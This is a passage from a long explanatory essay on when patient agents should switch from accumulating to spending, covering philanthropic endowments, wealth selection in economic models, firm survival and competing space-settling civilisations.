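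Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020) present a longer version of the case in an 80,000 Hours Podcast interview with Philip Trammell, an Oxford economist. At 5 percent a year, $1,000 grows to about $17 million in two centuries. Trammell's explanation is that most people are impatient, so they sell claims on the distant future at low prices. A hundred-year lease on a piece of land costs about 90 percent as much as buying it outright, so a patient buyer can get the land from year 100 onwards for about a tenth of the full price.

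Other donors can strengthen the case for waiting. If a patient donor funds something that impatient donors also support, the impatient donors may give less in response. Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, finds that the patient donor often does best to spend nothing until wealthy enough to influence the others' spending schedules with subsidies. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, finds that patient donors save everything for long periods even when all donors respond to each other's plans.

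The return that matters is growth in the good the money can do, which may be much slower than growth in the money itself. In *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, the people who receive the donation get richer over time, so a fixed sum helps them less the later it arrives. If their incomes grow by 3 percent a year and the investment by 5 percent, waiting gains only about 2 percent a year. *Two Arguments Against Patient Philanthropy* objects that the case for waiting depends on returns staying above economic growth.

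Learning can raise the return from waiting. *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate* lists cost estimates from the charity evaluator GiveWell for its most cost-effective charity each year. After inflation, the estimated cost of doing as much good as saving one life fell from $3,463 in 2013 to $443 in 2019. If these estimates were right, a donor who waited those six years could have done almost eight times as much good, even without interest. But this can't continue indefinitely, because a donor who has found the best use for the money has nothing further to learn. Growth from learning therefore slows, so it can justify waiting for years or decades but not forever.

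The case for waiting is also weaker when the horizon may be close. Trammell accepts that donors who expect transformative AI soon have a strong reason to spend now, because it could be dangerous or could make later charity unnecessary. He also thinks AI might raise the return on savings and make institutions more durable, so its effect on whether to spend or wait is unclear over longer periods.

Benjamin Franklin's bequest was a real test of waiting. He left £1,000 each to Philadelphia and Boston, to be invested for 200 years. Overcoming Bias' *Parable of the Multiplier Hole* reports that by 1990 the two funds had grown 35-fold and 76-fold after inflation, or about 2 percent a year. The investments did somewhat better than this, because the cities spent part of the money after the first century, as the will allowed. Even so, both funds grew far less than the 17,000-fold that 5 percent a year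 would have produced.

### How long endowments last

The usual objection to waiting for centuries is that hardly any institution lasts that long. If 99 percent of organisations fail within a century, as some critics of perpetual trusts estimate, the hazard rate is about 4.6 percent a year. The expected value of an endowment that grows by 5 percent a year would then be only about 1.5 times as large after a century. If returns were 4 percent, spending immediately would be better.

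Trammell's estimate is much lower. He looked briefly at institutions from roughly the past thousand years that had clear values and were meant to last. He estimated that half a percent of them failed or lost their purpose each year, which implies an average life of about 200 years. At that rate, 61 percent would survive a century, and the same endowment's expected value would grow 90-fold.

Neither figure is reliable. Most organisations never tried to last for centuries, so their failure rate is probably higher than that of a carefully designed trust. Trammell calls his own estimate very tentative, and it may be too low because institutions that survived are easier to find than those that vanished.

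According to Trammell, the Islamic endowments known as waqfs came to own between a tenth and a third of the economies of Egypt, Persia and the Ottoman Empire, but most were eventually lost to expropriation or the First World War. When one government seizes thousands of endowments, their failures are closer to one event than to thousands of independent ones. This makes the hazard rate harder to estimate, but it doesn't make a new endowment any safer from seizure.

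*Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate* notes that among 23 major countries between 1900 and 2018, only Russia and China seized assets nationwide, a rate of under a tenth of a percent a year. That figure leaves out seizures aimed at particular owners, and a large endowment is an obvious target. If the hazard rate rises with wealth, there can be a best date to spend even when returns never slow. Suppose the hazard rate starts at zero and rises by half a percentage point each time the endowment doubles. With returns of 5 percent, the hazard rate matches the return after ten doublings, or about 139 years, and the trustees should spend then.

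### Loss of purpose as a hazard

The hazard rate should include the chance that an endowment survives but stops serving its founder's purpose. If new trustees prefer to spend the money on something other than concerts, the founder's expected number of concerts falls just as it would if the money were stolen. Suppose an endowment has a half percent chance each year of being destroyed and another half percent chance of losing its purpose. The total hazard is then 1 percent a year, and the best date to spend in the example with slowing growth is year 161 instead of year 230.

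This treats the new purpose as worthless to the founder. If the new trustees pay for opera instead, the loss is partial and should count for less than a theft, but it should count for more if they fund something the founder opposed.

Trammell gives the example of medieval religious orders, several of which began with vows of poverty and had palaces two centuries later. Reformers sometimes founded stricter branches, but the money stayed with the original order. A rigid charter can prevent an institution from drifting from its founding purpose, but that purpose may become obsolete. ScotsCare, a charity founded centuries ago for poor Scots in London, may now have more money than it needs for its original purpose.

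A foundation may become more likely to hoard its money after its founder dies. Galle (2021), in *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead*, used tax returns to study what happens to American foundations when their last living donor dies. Administrative costs as a proportion of grants rose by about 12 percent, and the share of assets spent each year fell by about 7 percent. Donors die at fairly random times, so their deaths probably caused these changes. Galle interprets the changes as agency costs, losses that arise when managers serve their own interests instead of those of the person they work for.

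However, the fall in spending could account for much of the rise in costs relative to grants. If a foundation makes 7 percent fewer grants and its staff costs stay the same, that ratio rises by about 7.5 percent. Lower spending could also reflect patience, but patience would not explain why spending falls just when the donor can no longer watch. This is a problem for any founder who tells trustees to wait for the best moment, because managers who enjoy running a large endowment can give the same reasons for waiting as managers who are loyal to its purpose.

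Individuals seem to lose their purpose much faster than institutions. *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate* uses surveys of effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good, to estimate that about 10 percent of them stop giving or change their aims each year. If that is right, a donor who would save alone and earn 5 percent a year should give now. The same donor could reasonably wait by entrusting the money to an institution with only a 0.5 percent chance per year of losing its purpose.

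## What selection rewards: descendants, not spending

A good charter may keep an endowment serving its founder's purpose for centuries, but rivals may still grow faster. A plant, by contrast, faces no conflict between reproducing and keeping up with rival lineages, because a lineage keeps up by reproducing. Its seeds inherit the timing of its switch from growth to reproduction, so selection works against plants that switch too late as well as those that switch too early.

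Terminal spending produces no descendants. Suppose three foundations start with equal endowments. One spends everything in year 100, another spends everything in year 200, and the third never spends. In year 201, only the third has any money. The other two may have paid for thousands of concerts, but concerts don't create new foundations with the same plan. In plants, selection moves the switch from growth to reproduction towards the date that yields the most seed. This limits even their competition for height, since every plant eventually needs to make seeds. Selection among competing foundations has no such limit and only ever favours switching to spending later.

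### What 1 percent a year costs

Let two agents start with equal stocks that grow at the same rate $g$. One spends nothing, and the other spends a constant share $s$ of its stock each year. After $t$ years, the ratio of their stocks is

$$\frac{e^{gt}}{e^{(g-s)t}} = e^{st}.$$

At 1 percent a year for 700 years, this is $e^7$, or about 1,100. The growth rate cancels out, so fast growth doesn't help the spender keep up.

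| Share spent each year | Rival's lead after 100 years | After 300 years | After 700 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| 0.5% | 1.6 times | 4.5 times | 33 times |
| 1% | 2.7 times | 20 times | 1,100 times |
| 2.5% | 12 times | 1,800 times | 40 million times |

The last row uses the share that a perfectly patient agent with $\eta = 2$ should spend if it has no rivals and its money grows by 5 percent a year. If the agent spends that share for 700 years while a rival spends nothing, it ends up with one forty-millionth as much money as the rival.

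Until it starts spending, a late spender is the same size as a rival that never spends. If the late spender starts in year 700, it has 1,100 times as much as the 1 percent spender has left. By then the 1 percent spender has had seven centuries of concerts, which may not have been a mistake if it wanted concerts in each of those centuries. But it now has almost no influence over anything that depends on relative size.

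The gap keeps widening only if growth has no limit or the agents share a limit. Suppose each agent's stock has its own ceiling and grows logistically, starting at 5 percent a year. An agent that spends 1 percent of its stock each year then levels off at 80 percent of the ceiling and falls no further behind. If the agents instead draw on one pool, so that their combined size slows everyone's growth equally, the spender keeps losing ground by 1 percent a year relative to an agent that spends nothing, which gradually takes over the pool. Steady spending is therefore much safer for an agent whose rivals can't use the resources it leaves unclaimed.

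### The patient end up with the capital

Impatient agents spend a larger share of their stock each year, so they should fall behind in the same way. For an agent with $\eta = 1$, the best share to spend equals its discount rate. If one household discounts the future at 2 percent a year and another at 3 percent, and neither has any other income, the first household's stock grows by 1 percent a year relative to the second's.

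Frank Ramsey ended his 1928 paper on saving with a prediction of this kind. He expected society to divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". *On Ramsey's conjecture* (Mitra and Sorger, 2013) describes how far economists have proved it.

The economist Robert Becker confirmed a version of this in 1980. His model has a fixed number of households that live forever, earn wages, and can save but not borrow. Each extra unit of capital adds less to output than the one before. The model has only one steady state, in which the most patient household owns all the capital and everyone else spends exactly their wages. The most patient household saves until the return on capital, after wear and tear, falls to its own discount rate, and that return is too low for any other household to want to save.

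In a 1982 model by Truman Bewley, households can also borrow, and the impatient ones do even worse. After some date they consume nothing, because they have already spent the value of their future wages.

Becker's result describes a steady state, but an economy may not reach it when time passes in discrete steps. Mitra and Sorger cite one example in which impatient households keep regaining some capital, and another in which the most patient household repeatedly runs out of it. They prove that if time is continuous, the most patient household owns all the capital after some finite date. These results all assume perfect foresight and households that never die or change their preferences, so they are better evidence about which households tend to gain capital than about who will own it in a real economy.

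If the winner in Becker's model has a discount rate of 2 percent, it ends up spending its wage plus 2 percent of its capital every year, while its capital stays the same size. It can keep doing this because no other household is patient enough to save at a 2 percent return. If a household arrived that saved everything, its growing capital would push the return below 2 percent. The previous winner would then prefer to run down its own capital, and would eventually have none. Selection for patience therefore favours whichever agent present spends least, and how much that agent spends depends on who else is competing.

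### When accurate beliefs outweigh patience

Investors' forecasts also affect their share of wealth. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, study traders who bet against each other on uncertain events. Markets select among them by moving wealth between existing traders. Blume and Easley stress that this selection isn't biological, and nothing in the models corresponds to a gene.

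In their simplest example, either A or B happens in each period, and every trader has logarithmic preferences ($\eta = 1$). Each trader spends a fixed share of wealth and divides the rest between bets on A and B in proportion to how likely the trader thinks each event is. Suppose A happens 60 percent of the time, and one trader knows this while another thinks the chance is 50 percent. The ratio of the accurate trader's wealth to the other's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, each time A happens and by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, each time B happens. Over ten periods with six As and four Bs, the accurate trader gains about 22 percent on the other, or 2 percent a period.

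Blume and Easley combine the two influences in a survival index. If $\beta$ is the weight a trader puts on the next period relative to the present one, $p_s$ is the true chance of event $s$ and $q_s$ is the chance the trader assigns to it, the index is

$$\ln\beta - \sum_s p_s \ln\frac{p_s}{q_s}.$$

The sum measures the error in the trader's beliefs, and is zero if they are right. Any trader whose index is below the highest one in the market eventually vanishes, meaning its consumption falls towards zero. In the example, the mistaken trader's error lowers its index as much as an extra 2 percentage points of impatience would. If that trader discounts the future at 2 percent a period and the accurate one at 3 percent, their indices are about −0.04 and −0.03, so the mistaken trader vanishes even though it is more patient.

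Attitudes to risk don't affect which traders survive, even though cautious and bold traders place very different bets. This result requires markets in which traders can bet on every possible event, and an economy whose total resources neither grow nor shrink too fast. Blume and Easley (2006) show in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* that it can fail when some of these markets are missing. Real markets don't let people insure against everything, so impatient or mistaken traders may last longer than the index implies.

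An agent that plans to wait 700 years before spending therefore needs good judgement as well as patience. A forecasting error as large as the one in the example would set it back more than spending 1 percent of its stock every year.

### Firms that pay out too much to survive

Milton Friedman argued that economists can assume surviving firms maximise profits, because competition removes those that don't. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, a firm has a stock of capital and earns an uncertain amount at each moment. It can keep its earnings or pay them out, and it fails if its capital reaches zero. They define profit as the expected total of the firm's payouts, discounted at the market interest rate.

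To maximise profit, the firm should pay out nothing until its capital reaches a certain level, and from then on pay out everything above that level. An extra pound kept in the firm supports future earnings and protects against failure, so it is worth more than a pound paid out when capital is below that level, but less when capital is above it. The same kind of stopping rule determined when an animal should stop growing. But because the firm's capital can never rise above the chosen level, a long enough run of losses will eventually use it all up. Dutta and Radner prove that the firm is certain to fail, and that its expected life is finite.

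A firm that pays out less can last forever. Suppose its earnings average $m$ a year with variance $v$, it starts with capital $y$, and it pays out a constant amount $w$ each year. If $w$ is less than $m$, its chance of never failing is

$$1 - e^{-2(m-w)y/v}.$$

For example, a firm might start with £10 million and earn an average of £1 million a year, with a standard deviation of £2 million.

| Yearly payout | Chance of lasting forever |
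|---|---|
| Nothing | 99% |
| £0.5 million | 92% |
| £0.9 million | 39% |
| £1 million or more | 0% |

Dutta and Radner show that a cautious firm can attract investors if it is unusually productive, because it can pay them the going rate and still keep some of its earnings as a reserve. If each new generation of firms includes a few with some chance of lasting forever, these accumulate, while profit-maximising firms eventually fail. After a long time, almost none of the surviving firms are profit-maximisers. This does not hold if anyone can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, because then no firm can keep a reserve and still attract investors.

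A profit-maximising firm resembles an adult animal, which stops growing at its best size, turns its surplus into offspring and eventually dies. The animal's offspring inherit its schedule of growth and reproduction, but the firm's payouts don't create new firms with the same policy. Its owners still received the largest expected payouts available. But someone who surveyed the surviving firms a century later would find mostly cautious ones, and could wrongly conclude that caution had served their owners best.

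This is milder than the pressure in the 1 percent example. The firms in the main model compete for investment but not for customers, so a firm that regularly pays out half its average earnings can survive indefinitely. Such a firm mainly needs a reserve, but a reserve is no longer enough once it has direct rivals that can use their greater size against it.

### Why evolved creatures are impatient

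If patience wins in markets, it may seem odd that evolution produced such impatient animals. But their ancestors were competing to leave descendants, and a descendant is an imperfect copy. Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, asks how much a mother should give up today to benefit her daughter one generation later, when the daughter reaches the age the mother is now. A daughter carries half her mother's genes, so the benefit must be at least twice the cost for selection to favour the gift. If $T$ is the length of a generation and the population isn't growing, this means a discount rate $i$ for which $e^{iT} = 2$, or

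$$i = \frac{\ln 2}{T}.$$

With a generation of 28.9 years, the figure for Taiwan in 1906, the discount rate is 2.4 percent a year, which Rogers notes is close to long-run interest rates. He also calculates that young adults should discount the near future more steeply. A woman of 20 should value a benefit that arrives when she is 40 about 53 percent as much as the same benefit now, an average discount of 3.2 percent a year.

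The match with interest rates is weak support. Robson and Szentes (2008), in *Evolution of time preference by natural selection*, show that the 2 percent figure doesn't follow, because the calculation assumes that mothers make transfers of this kind, and the best schedule may include none. Robson and Samuelson (2009), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, find that evolution favours the familiar discount rate, the sum of the hazard rate and population growth, when each individual's risks are separate, and a higher one when survival rates vary for everyone at once. That could explain some of the impatience biologists observe. According to Tannira and Bettencourt, people and animals discount the future 10 to 100 times as steeply as mortality alone predicts.

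The factor of two in Rogers's argument reflects a real difference between organisms and institutions. An agent that passed on its whole stock and all its aims to an exact copy would have no reason to discount for relatedness. If a person with evolved preferences competed with such an agent in Becker's economy, the person would gradually lose all their capital to it.

People also use wealth in ways that don't lead to more descendants. The Royal Society's *Small family size increases the wealth of descendants but reduces evolutionary success* (2012) summarises a study of Swedish families by Anna Goodman and colleagues at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. They tested the idea that having few children is a long-term investment because richer children eventually produce more grandchildren and great-grandchildren. Small family size raised descendants' social and economic position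 for up to four generations, but reduced the number of descendants.

Parents who choose small families may differ from others in many ways, so the study can't establish that family size alone caused the difference in status. The lower number of descendants is harder to attribute to such differences. If a couple has two children instead of four, each child must have twice as many offspring to produce the same number of grandchildren, and in these families the extra status didn't lead to that many. The families gained status but had fewer descendants, so an account of what selection rewards has to specify whether the reward is wealth or descendants.

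### Patience in the service of any goal

Some writers on the far future draw an optimistic conclusion from the advantage of patience. An agent that wants to fill the world with happy people and one that wants to fill it with copies of itself both need resources first. If the altruist gave out benefits while its rival expanded, the rival would decide what the world looked like. A far-sighted altruist would therefore expand just as hard and spend later. If all agents reasoned this way, selection would favour patience whatever the agents' values. Patient investors would accumulate wealth, people who cared about the future might have more children to influence it, and patient political movements would try to shape institutions for the next century rather than win this year's dispute. These writers add that most people's selfish wishes concern the near future, while their wishes for the distant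 future are largely altruistic.

Proponents of the argument give two reasons why history doesn't look like this. First, animals can't plan backwards from a distant goal, so they evolved immediate drives to eat, compete and breed. Second, neither parents nor founders can pass on their values reliably. A foundation that grows has to hire outsiders, whose own values gradually replace the founder's. Proponents expect both limits to weaken if people can build organisations or machines that plan far ahead and keep their aims.

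One critic replied that this assumes someone will build such agents, with the right values, before competition has changed the values worth preserving. It also assumes the agents can survive against less stable rivals, but the only stable designs available in time might be too inefficient to do so. The response was that a competitor unable to think about the future should be weak in the long run, unless it can win an irreversible victory early.

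The cost of stability can matter even without an early defeat, because it compounds like spending. Suppose a foundation has a 0.5 percent chance of losing its purpose each year, but can prevent this by spending 0.3 percent of its endowment a year on safeguards. After 700 years, a foundation that paid for safeguards is about an eighth of the size of one that didn't, but an unprotected foundation has only a 3 percent chance of still serving its founder's purpose. The founder should pay for safeguards, because they make the expected amount left for the original purpose about four times as large. But most of the wealth will belong to unprotected foundations, with whatever purposes they have acquired.

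The optimistic conclusion is also weak because patience helps a fanatic as much as an altruist. A fanatic may be more willing to seize power or recruit by fear, while an altruist who worries about doing harm may hesitate when bold action would bring more influence. Selection for patience therefore gives little reason to expect any particular set of values to win.

Robin Hanson, who argued for investing to give later, expects selection to go further and change what agents want. In *On Evolved Values* (Hanson, 2021), he predicts that after enough further evolution, our descendants will know explicitly that they value having more descendants. People now have many habits and desires that only roughly served that end in past environments. Hanson argues that a simple explicit goal would be a better guide in varied and changing surroundings, for artificial descendants as well as biological ones.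 Someone who builds a useful bridge but has fewer descendants as a result may benefit civilisation now, but leaves fewer people inclined to build bridges later. The only alternative Hanson sees is to stop evolution, which would need a strong government over the whole civilisation, and he thinks the risk of stagnation is too great to justify that.

This conflicts with the claim that values don't matter to selection. Until the switch date, a perfect late spender accumulates exactly as much as an agent that wants only descendants, so competition can't favour either. Hanson's prediction needs some difference between them. The late spender might give in to temptation and spend early, or make worse decisions because it has to work out afresh why expansion serves its goal. If such lapses shrink it by even a tenth of a percent a year relative to its rival, it will be half the rival's size after 700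 years. Hanson's argument is therefore strong only against agents prone to such lapses.

Hanson later softened the prediction in *More On Evolved Values*, which compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, whose job is to make a good impression. An agent that wants only long-term influence may still profess other values to show which allies it supports. Since different coalitions would need different values to identify themselves, publicly stated values could stay varied and fairly close to today's. If so, an agent saying it will one day spend its wealth on music would be poor evidence that it will.

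### A plan that nothing maintains

In the early 1950s the British biologist Peter Medawar explained ageing by pointing out that selection weakens with age. Even animals that never deteriorated would die of accidents, so fewer would be alive at each later age to reproduce. Suppose adults breed at a constant rate and face a hazard rate of 10 percent a year. Only 5 percent of an adult's expected offspring arrive more than 30 years after maturity, and only a quarter of a percent after 60 years. A gene that killed its carriers 60 years after maturity would barely reduce their expected number of offspring, so it could persist. Selection usually wouldn't act at all against a gene that killed animals only after they had finished reproducing. Animals that help their relatives are an exception. As Rogers notes, a benefit to a woman of 50 can't increase the number of her own children, but it may increase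 her daughter's.

A plan to spend after the competition ends has no effect while the competition lasts, so a late spender can keep up with any rival and selection doesn't remove the plan. But selection doesn't preserve it either, because a foundation grows just as fast if new trustees quietly drop its plan to pay for concerts. By contrast, a mutation that damages a plant's ability to make seed tends to disappear, because plants that carry it leave fewer offspring.

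Suppose half of all competing agents are late spenders and half intend never to spend, and each year half a percent of the late spenders lose their intention to spend. After 700 years, late spenders make up only 1.5 percent of the total, even though they never lost a contest. Hoarders might also acquire something they want to spend on. If a tenth of a percent of them did so each year, late spenders would settle at about 17 percent. These rates are invented, but the final share depends on how often plans change in each direction, not on which plan was better.

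Mistakes about when the competition ends would reduce that share further. A late spender that stops accumulating too early loses its stock or falls behind, while one that waits too long keeps its stock and can still spend it later. The longer a competition lasts, the more its remaining agents will tend to be those slow to believe it has ended.

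## Space settlement: accumulating until nothing is left to claim

A competition to settle space should end because only a limited number of galaxies are reachable, whereas foundations could compete for donors indefinitely. Space settlement is also the only case where writers have applied models of growth followed by seeding to competing civilisations. Nobody has observed such a civilisation, so the argument for these models depends on their physics and their assumptions about behaviour.

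### From seed to seed

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models colonists who spread between "oases", such as stars, with nearly empty space between them. Each generation goes through the same cycle:

1. A seed lands at an unoccupied oasis with enough information and equipment to turn local matter into capital, such as mines and power stations.
2. The capital produces more capital, quickly at first and then more slowly as the colony uses up the best resources.
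3. The colony turns its capital into new seeds and launches them.
4. Most of the seeds break down or hit dust on the way. The survivors land and start again.

In the model, the first seed to reach an oasis keeps it, technology has stopped improving, and colonies differ in their strategies and pass them on to their descendants.

Let $R(s)$ be a colony's resources after $s$ years, $C$ the cost of a seed, and $A(x)$ the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive a journey of length $x$. At the frontier,

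$$\frac{R(s)}{C\,A(x)} = 1,$$

so each colony has, on average, one surviving offspring. If a strategy left more than one, colonists could use the surplus to leave earlier or fly further, and those who did so would pull ahead. After enough generations, the frontier contains only the strategies with the highest average speed, counting the time spent at oases.

In an invented example, seeds fly at half the speed of light and 90 percent of them fail in every 10 light-years.

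| Years before launch | Seeds launched | Distance at which one survives | Years from landing to landing | Average speed (share of light speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 20 light-years | 60 | 33.3% |
| 30 | 10,000 | 40 light-years | 110 | 36.4% |
| 40 | 100,000 | 50 light-years | 140 | 35.7% |
| 60 | 1,000,000 | 60 light-years | 180 | 33.3% |

The best of these dates is year 30. Waiting from year 20 to year 30 multiplies the number of seeds by 100, which adds 20 light-years of range, but waiting another decade multiplies them by only 10. Colonists who always launched in year 40 would finish crossing a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide 5,000 years after those who always launched in year 30, and would find the best oases taken.

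Hanson proves that when seeds fail at a constant rate per light-year, frontier colonies launch no seeds until their growth has begun to slow. Each colony then switches from growth to seeds almost as abruptly as an annual plant does. It puts all its capital into growth until its growth rate falls to the rate at which a seed loses value by leaving later, and then puts nearly all of it into seeds.

Hanson's later chapter, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, describes life at such a frontier as hard and without luxuries, because colonists who spent much on themselves would have fallen behind. Hanson gave at least a 5 percent chance that the chapter's assumptions would fit at least 5 percent of our descendants in a million years.

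### The colonists who fall behind

Random delays cause most lineages to fall behind the frontier. Latecomers have to accept poorer oases and send out more seeds that fly more slowly over shorter distances, so they fall further behind. In the 1998 model, they keep trying to catch up and abandon any oasis where growth is too slow. The wave therefore uses the resources that support fast growth and leaves the rest, as a wildfire burns kindling but leaves tree trunks. Hanson suggested that such a wave could have passed our part of the galaxy long ago, since we see vast amounts of starlight and matter that nobody seems to use.

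The later chapter allows for a different outcome, in which a few colonists stay behind. This barely slows the frontier. If a colony in the example keeps back the equivalent of one seed out of 10,000, its lineage loses less than a year over the 275,000-year crossing. Colonists with no realistic chance of regaining the frontier lose nothing in the race by settling down. One settled oasis could soon repopulate its neighbours, and Hanson expects that conquering even a moderately developed oasis would take more effort than it was worth. Long-term ownership of a region would then depend mainly on which frontier colonists left settlers there. Selection against leaving settlers is so weak that the settlers' aims could be fairly arbitrary.

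In an email discussion of the model, the programmer Hal Finney went further and argued that selection plays no part in what colonies do once the frontier is out of reach (Finney 2000, *Re: predictions if wave passed here*). He compared such colonies to animals past the age of reproduction, the same comparison that underlies Medawar's account of ageing.

Hanson replied with the example of people trapped in a submarine on the seabed. They will try to escape even if rescue is impossible, because their ancestors survived by trying in situations that only seemed hopeless. Colonists might likewise keep chasing a frontier they can't reach. Eugene Leitl (2000), in the same discussion, objected that selection continues behind the wave but favours different traits. A colony that still launches seeds after its neighbours have filled every nearby oasis wastes resources it needs to compete with them.

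These positions are compatible if they describe different periods. Selection at the frontier can't directly shape what happens far behind it, as Finney argued, but colonists start with habits inherited from the frontier. Once settlers compete for the same oases, the kind of selection Leitl described begins. Hanson added that this selection can act only if some colonists are inclined to settle, and guessed that most of those colonists would arrive in slower, later waves.

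### A civilisation that spends last

Suppose two civilisations start near each other. One wants to fill the universe with happy lives, while the other is a pure expander, which wants only to spread as fast as possible. The first could be a late spender, expanding as fast as its rival until every reachable galaxy has an owner, and only then creating the happy lives. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi credits the first argument of this kind to Carl Shulman in 2012.

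The plan adds almost nothing to the weight of a probe. A probe that can settle a new galaxy already has to carry an enormous store of technical and astronomical data, and the instructions for what to do at the end could be as short as an order to obey later messages from home. If they slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, it would be 0.01 light-years behind after 10 billion light-years, or about four days late. Chance differences in the dust along the route would affect its arrival time more.

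In an endless universe, even this handicap would eventually be decisive. After a trillion trillion light-years, the slower civilisation would be a trillion light-years behind, and its rival would surround it. So the argument holds only if there is a limit on how far anyone can go.

### Cosmic expansion as the end of the season

The accelerating expansion of the universe limits how much we can ever claim, because galaxies that are distant enough are now receding too fast for anything we send, even light, to reach them. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) calls the region we can still influence the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, with at least $10^{21}$ stars, but excludes 95 percent of the galaxies we can observe. *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) puts its edge at 4.71 billion parsecs, or about 15 billion light-years. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics*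 (2025), most galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond the edge.

More galaxies move out of reach every year, but Ord (2020) calculates in *The Precipice* that the yearly loss is only about one part in five billion, or roughly four galaxies. A civilisation without rivals could wait a million years before setting out and lose 0.02 percent of the galaxies it could have reached, so the need for speed comes almost entirely from competition.

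The edge affects a spreading civilisation much as the frost that ends the season affects a plant, because probes launched too late to reach an unclaimed galaxy can't recover the resources used on them. But a civilisation keeps the galaxies it has settled, so it is closer to the imaginary plant that could turn its whole body into seed on the last day.

This season ends gradually. If the universe expands roughly exponentially, probes that leave now at almost the speed of light will have reached about 73 percent of the reachable galaxies after 35 billion years and 97 percent after 71 billion. Because further settlement adds less and less, a civilisation with this plan avoids postponing its spending forever, unlike a foundation whose money always grows. It can also switch from accumulating to spending region by region, since galaxies near its starting point will have no unclaimed neighbours long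 before the frontier stops moving. If other civilisations are expanding towards it, the season ends sooner, when the fronts meet.

The limit on how far settlers can reach exists only if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. *Questioning Cosmic Acceleration with DESI* (2025) argues from recent data that expansion will instead halt in the distant future. If so, distance alone may never end the race to claim more. That claim goes well beyond standard cosmology, but the argument for spending last does depend on a cosmological forecast.

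Even with a limit, the slower civilisation can compete only if its handicap is very small. Suppose the two start 10 light-years apart, launch at the same time, and keep whatever they reach first. If one is slower by a small fraction $\varepsilon$, it gets only the destinations inside a sphere of radius about $10/(2\varepsilon)$ light-years.

| Handicap in speed | What the slower civilisation gets |
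|---|---|
| 1 part in 100 | A region about 500 light-years in radius |
| 1 part in a million | A region about 5 million light-years in radius |
| 1 part in a billion | About 3% of the reachable universe |
| 1 part in 10 billion | About 44% |
| 1 part in a trillion | Almost exactly half |

A slower civilisation loses less when rivals start far apart. If two civilisations began a billion light-years apart and one was 1 percent slower, it would still get about 44 percent of the territory. The plan is therefore most fragile when rivals leave from the same planet or neighbouring stars.

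### Whether the goal survives the journey

Finney doubted that intelligent beings would deliberately start a pure race, since nobody benefits from one. Finney thought a race was more likely to develop gradually, as colonies that cared less about the original purpose began to spread faster. But evolution needs variation, and Finney thought engineers could prevent variation by building checks into every copy, so that the original goals would last far longer than the expected history of the universe. Assadi makes a similar point about artificial general intelligence, which could use error correction to preserve complicated values and return to an earlier version if its goals drifted.

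Hanson answered that the difficulty is coordination. If one agency controlled all settlement, it could impose such checks. But if a few "sooners" left without permission and got ahead of the official colonists, the police would always arrive after the sooners had moved on. Hanson also suggested that if seeds are small, selection may remove costly extras such as "a memory of human desires". This matters for the trillionth-part estimate, which assumes that probes are so large and complex that the extra instructions hardly matter.

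The more generations settlement takes, the more chances the original goal has to change. Colonists who moved 40 light-years at a time, as in the earlier example, would need about 375 million generations to reach the edge. If each copying had a one-in-a-billion chance of changing the goal, about 31 percent of lineages would have lost it by then. Sandberg describes a civilisation that instead sends probes directly from one solar system to every reachable galaxy, so that only a few generations separate the founders from the last colonies. At the same error rate, almost no lineages would lose the goal, and selection would have little time to favour those that did.

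### Defending what it has claimed

A civilisation that saves its resources to use at the end must be able to keep them until then. Sandberg's model treats claimed resources as safe because a defender could destroy them before an invader took them, so the invader would spend resources on the attack and gain nothing. This threat deters rivals who want to use the resources, but is weaker against those who want to destroy them or get rid of a competitor.

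In a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith said he often meets people who feel sure that defenders have the advantage in space warfare, but that he was less confident. If defenders don't have the advantage, even a peaceful civilisation must keep building weapons. It can't negotiate limits with a rival that enjoys the arms race, and the weapons may use up many of the resources it was saving.

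One commenter on the talk guessed that defence was about 80 percent likely to have the advantage in most respects, and that leaving pure expanders unchecked might therefore lose about 20 percent of the future's value. Even if that is right, a defensive advantage would only help a civilisation keep the galaxies it already holds, not reach new ones first, and it would protect a pure expander's territory equally well.

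Assadi treats defence as one of three ways to avoid an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The other two are a world government and strong coordination between many parties. The rise of farming is a historical example of such competition. Early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported larger populations, which gradually took over the land. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without at least one of the three, its probability is at least the chance that all three fail. For example, with a 50 percent chance of no world government, a 50 percent chance that coordination then fails too, and a 20 percent chance that defence is also weak, the probability is at least 5 percent.

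A strong defensive advantage would let groups compete first and live by their own values later. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands had such protection until other people learned to cross oceans. Cosmic expansion may provide a more lasting version, because in roughly 100 billion years it will carry clusters of galaxies out of one another's reach. A civilisation that still held its cluster could then ignore every rival outside it. Rivals within the cluster would remain a danger. Assadi also doubts that people will forgo consumption for benefits so far in the future.

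### Rivals that burn what others want to keep

Carlsmith's main concern in the talk is the strategy-stealing assumption, a term from an essay by Paul Christiano. The assumption is that agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage, because they can copy whatever strategy their rivals use. The plan to spend last is an example of strategy stealing.

The assumption can fail if winning requires an agent to destroy what it wants to keep. Carlsmith imagines locust-like value systems, which aim only to consume resources as fast as possible. On reaching a galaxy, locusts might burn all of it to travel 1 percent faster to the next. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) describes similar aggressive expanders, which use up every galaxy they encounter and move on. An agent that wants happy lives can't do this everywhere, because it would have nothing left to spend on them. Two civilisations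 that both wanted the galaxies intact would gain from agreeing to burn less, but locusts have no reason to agree, so the agent can't negotiate with them either.

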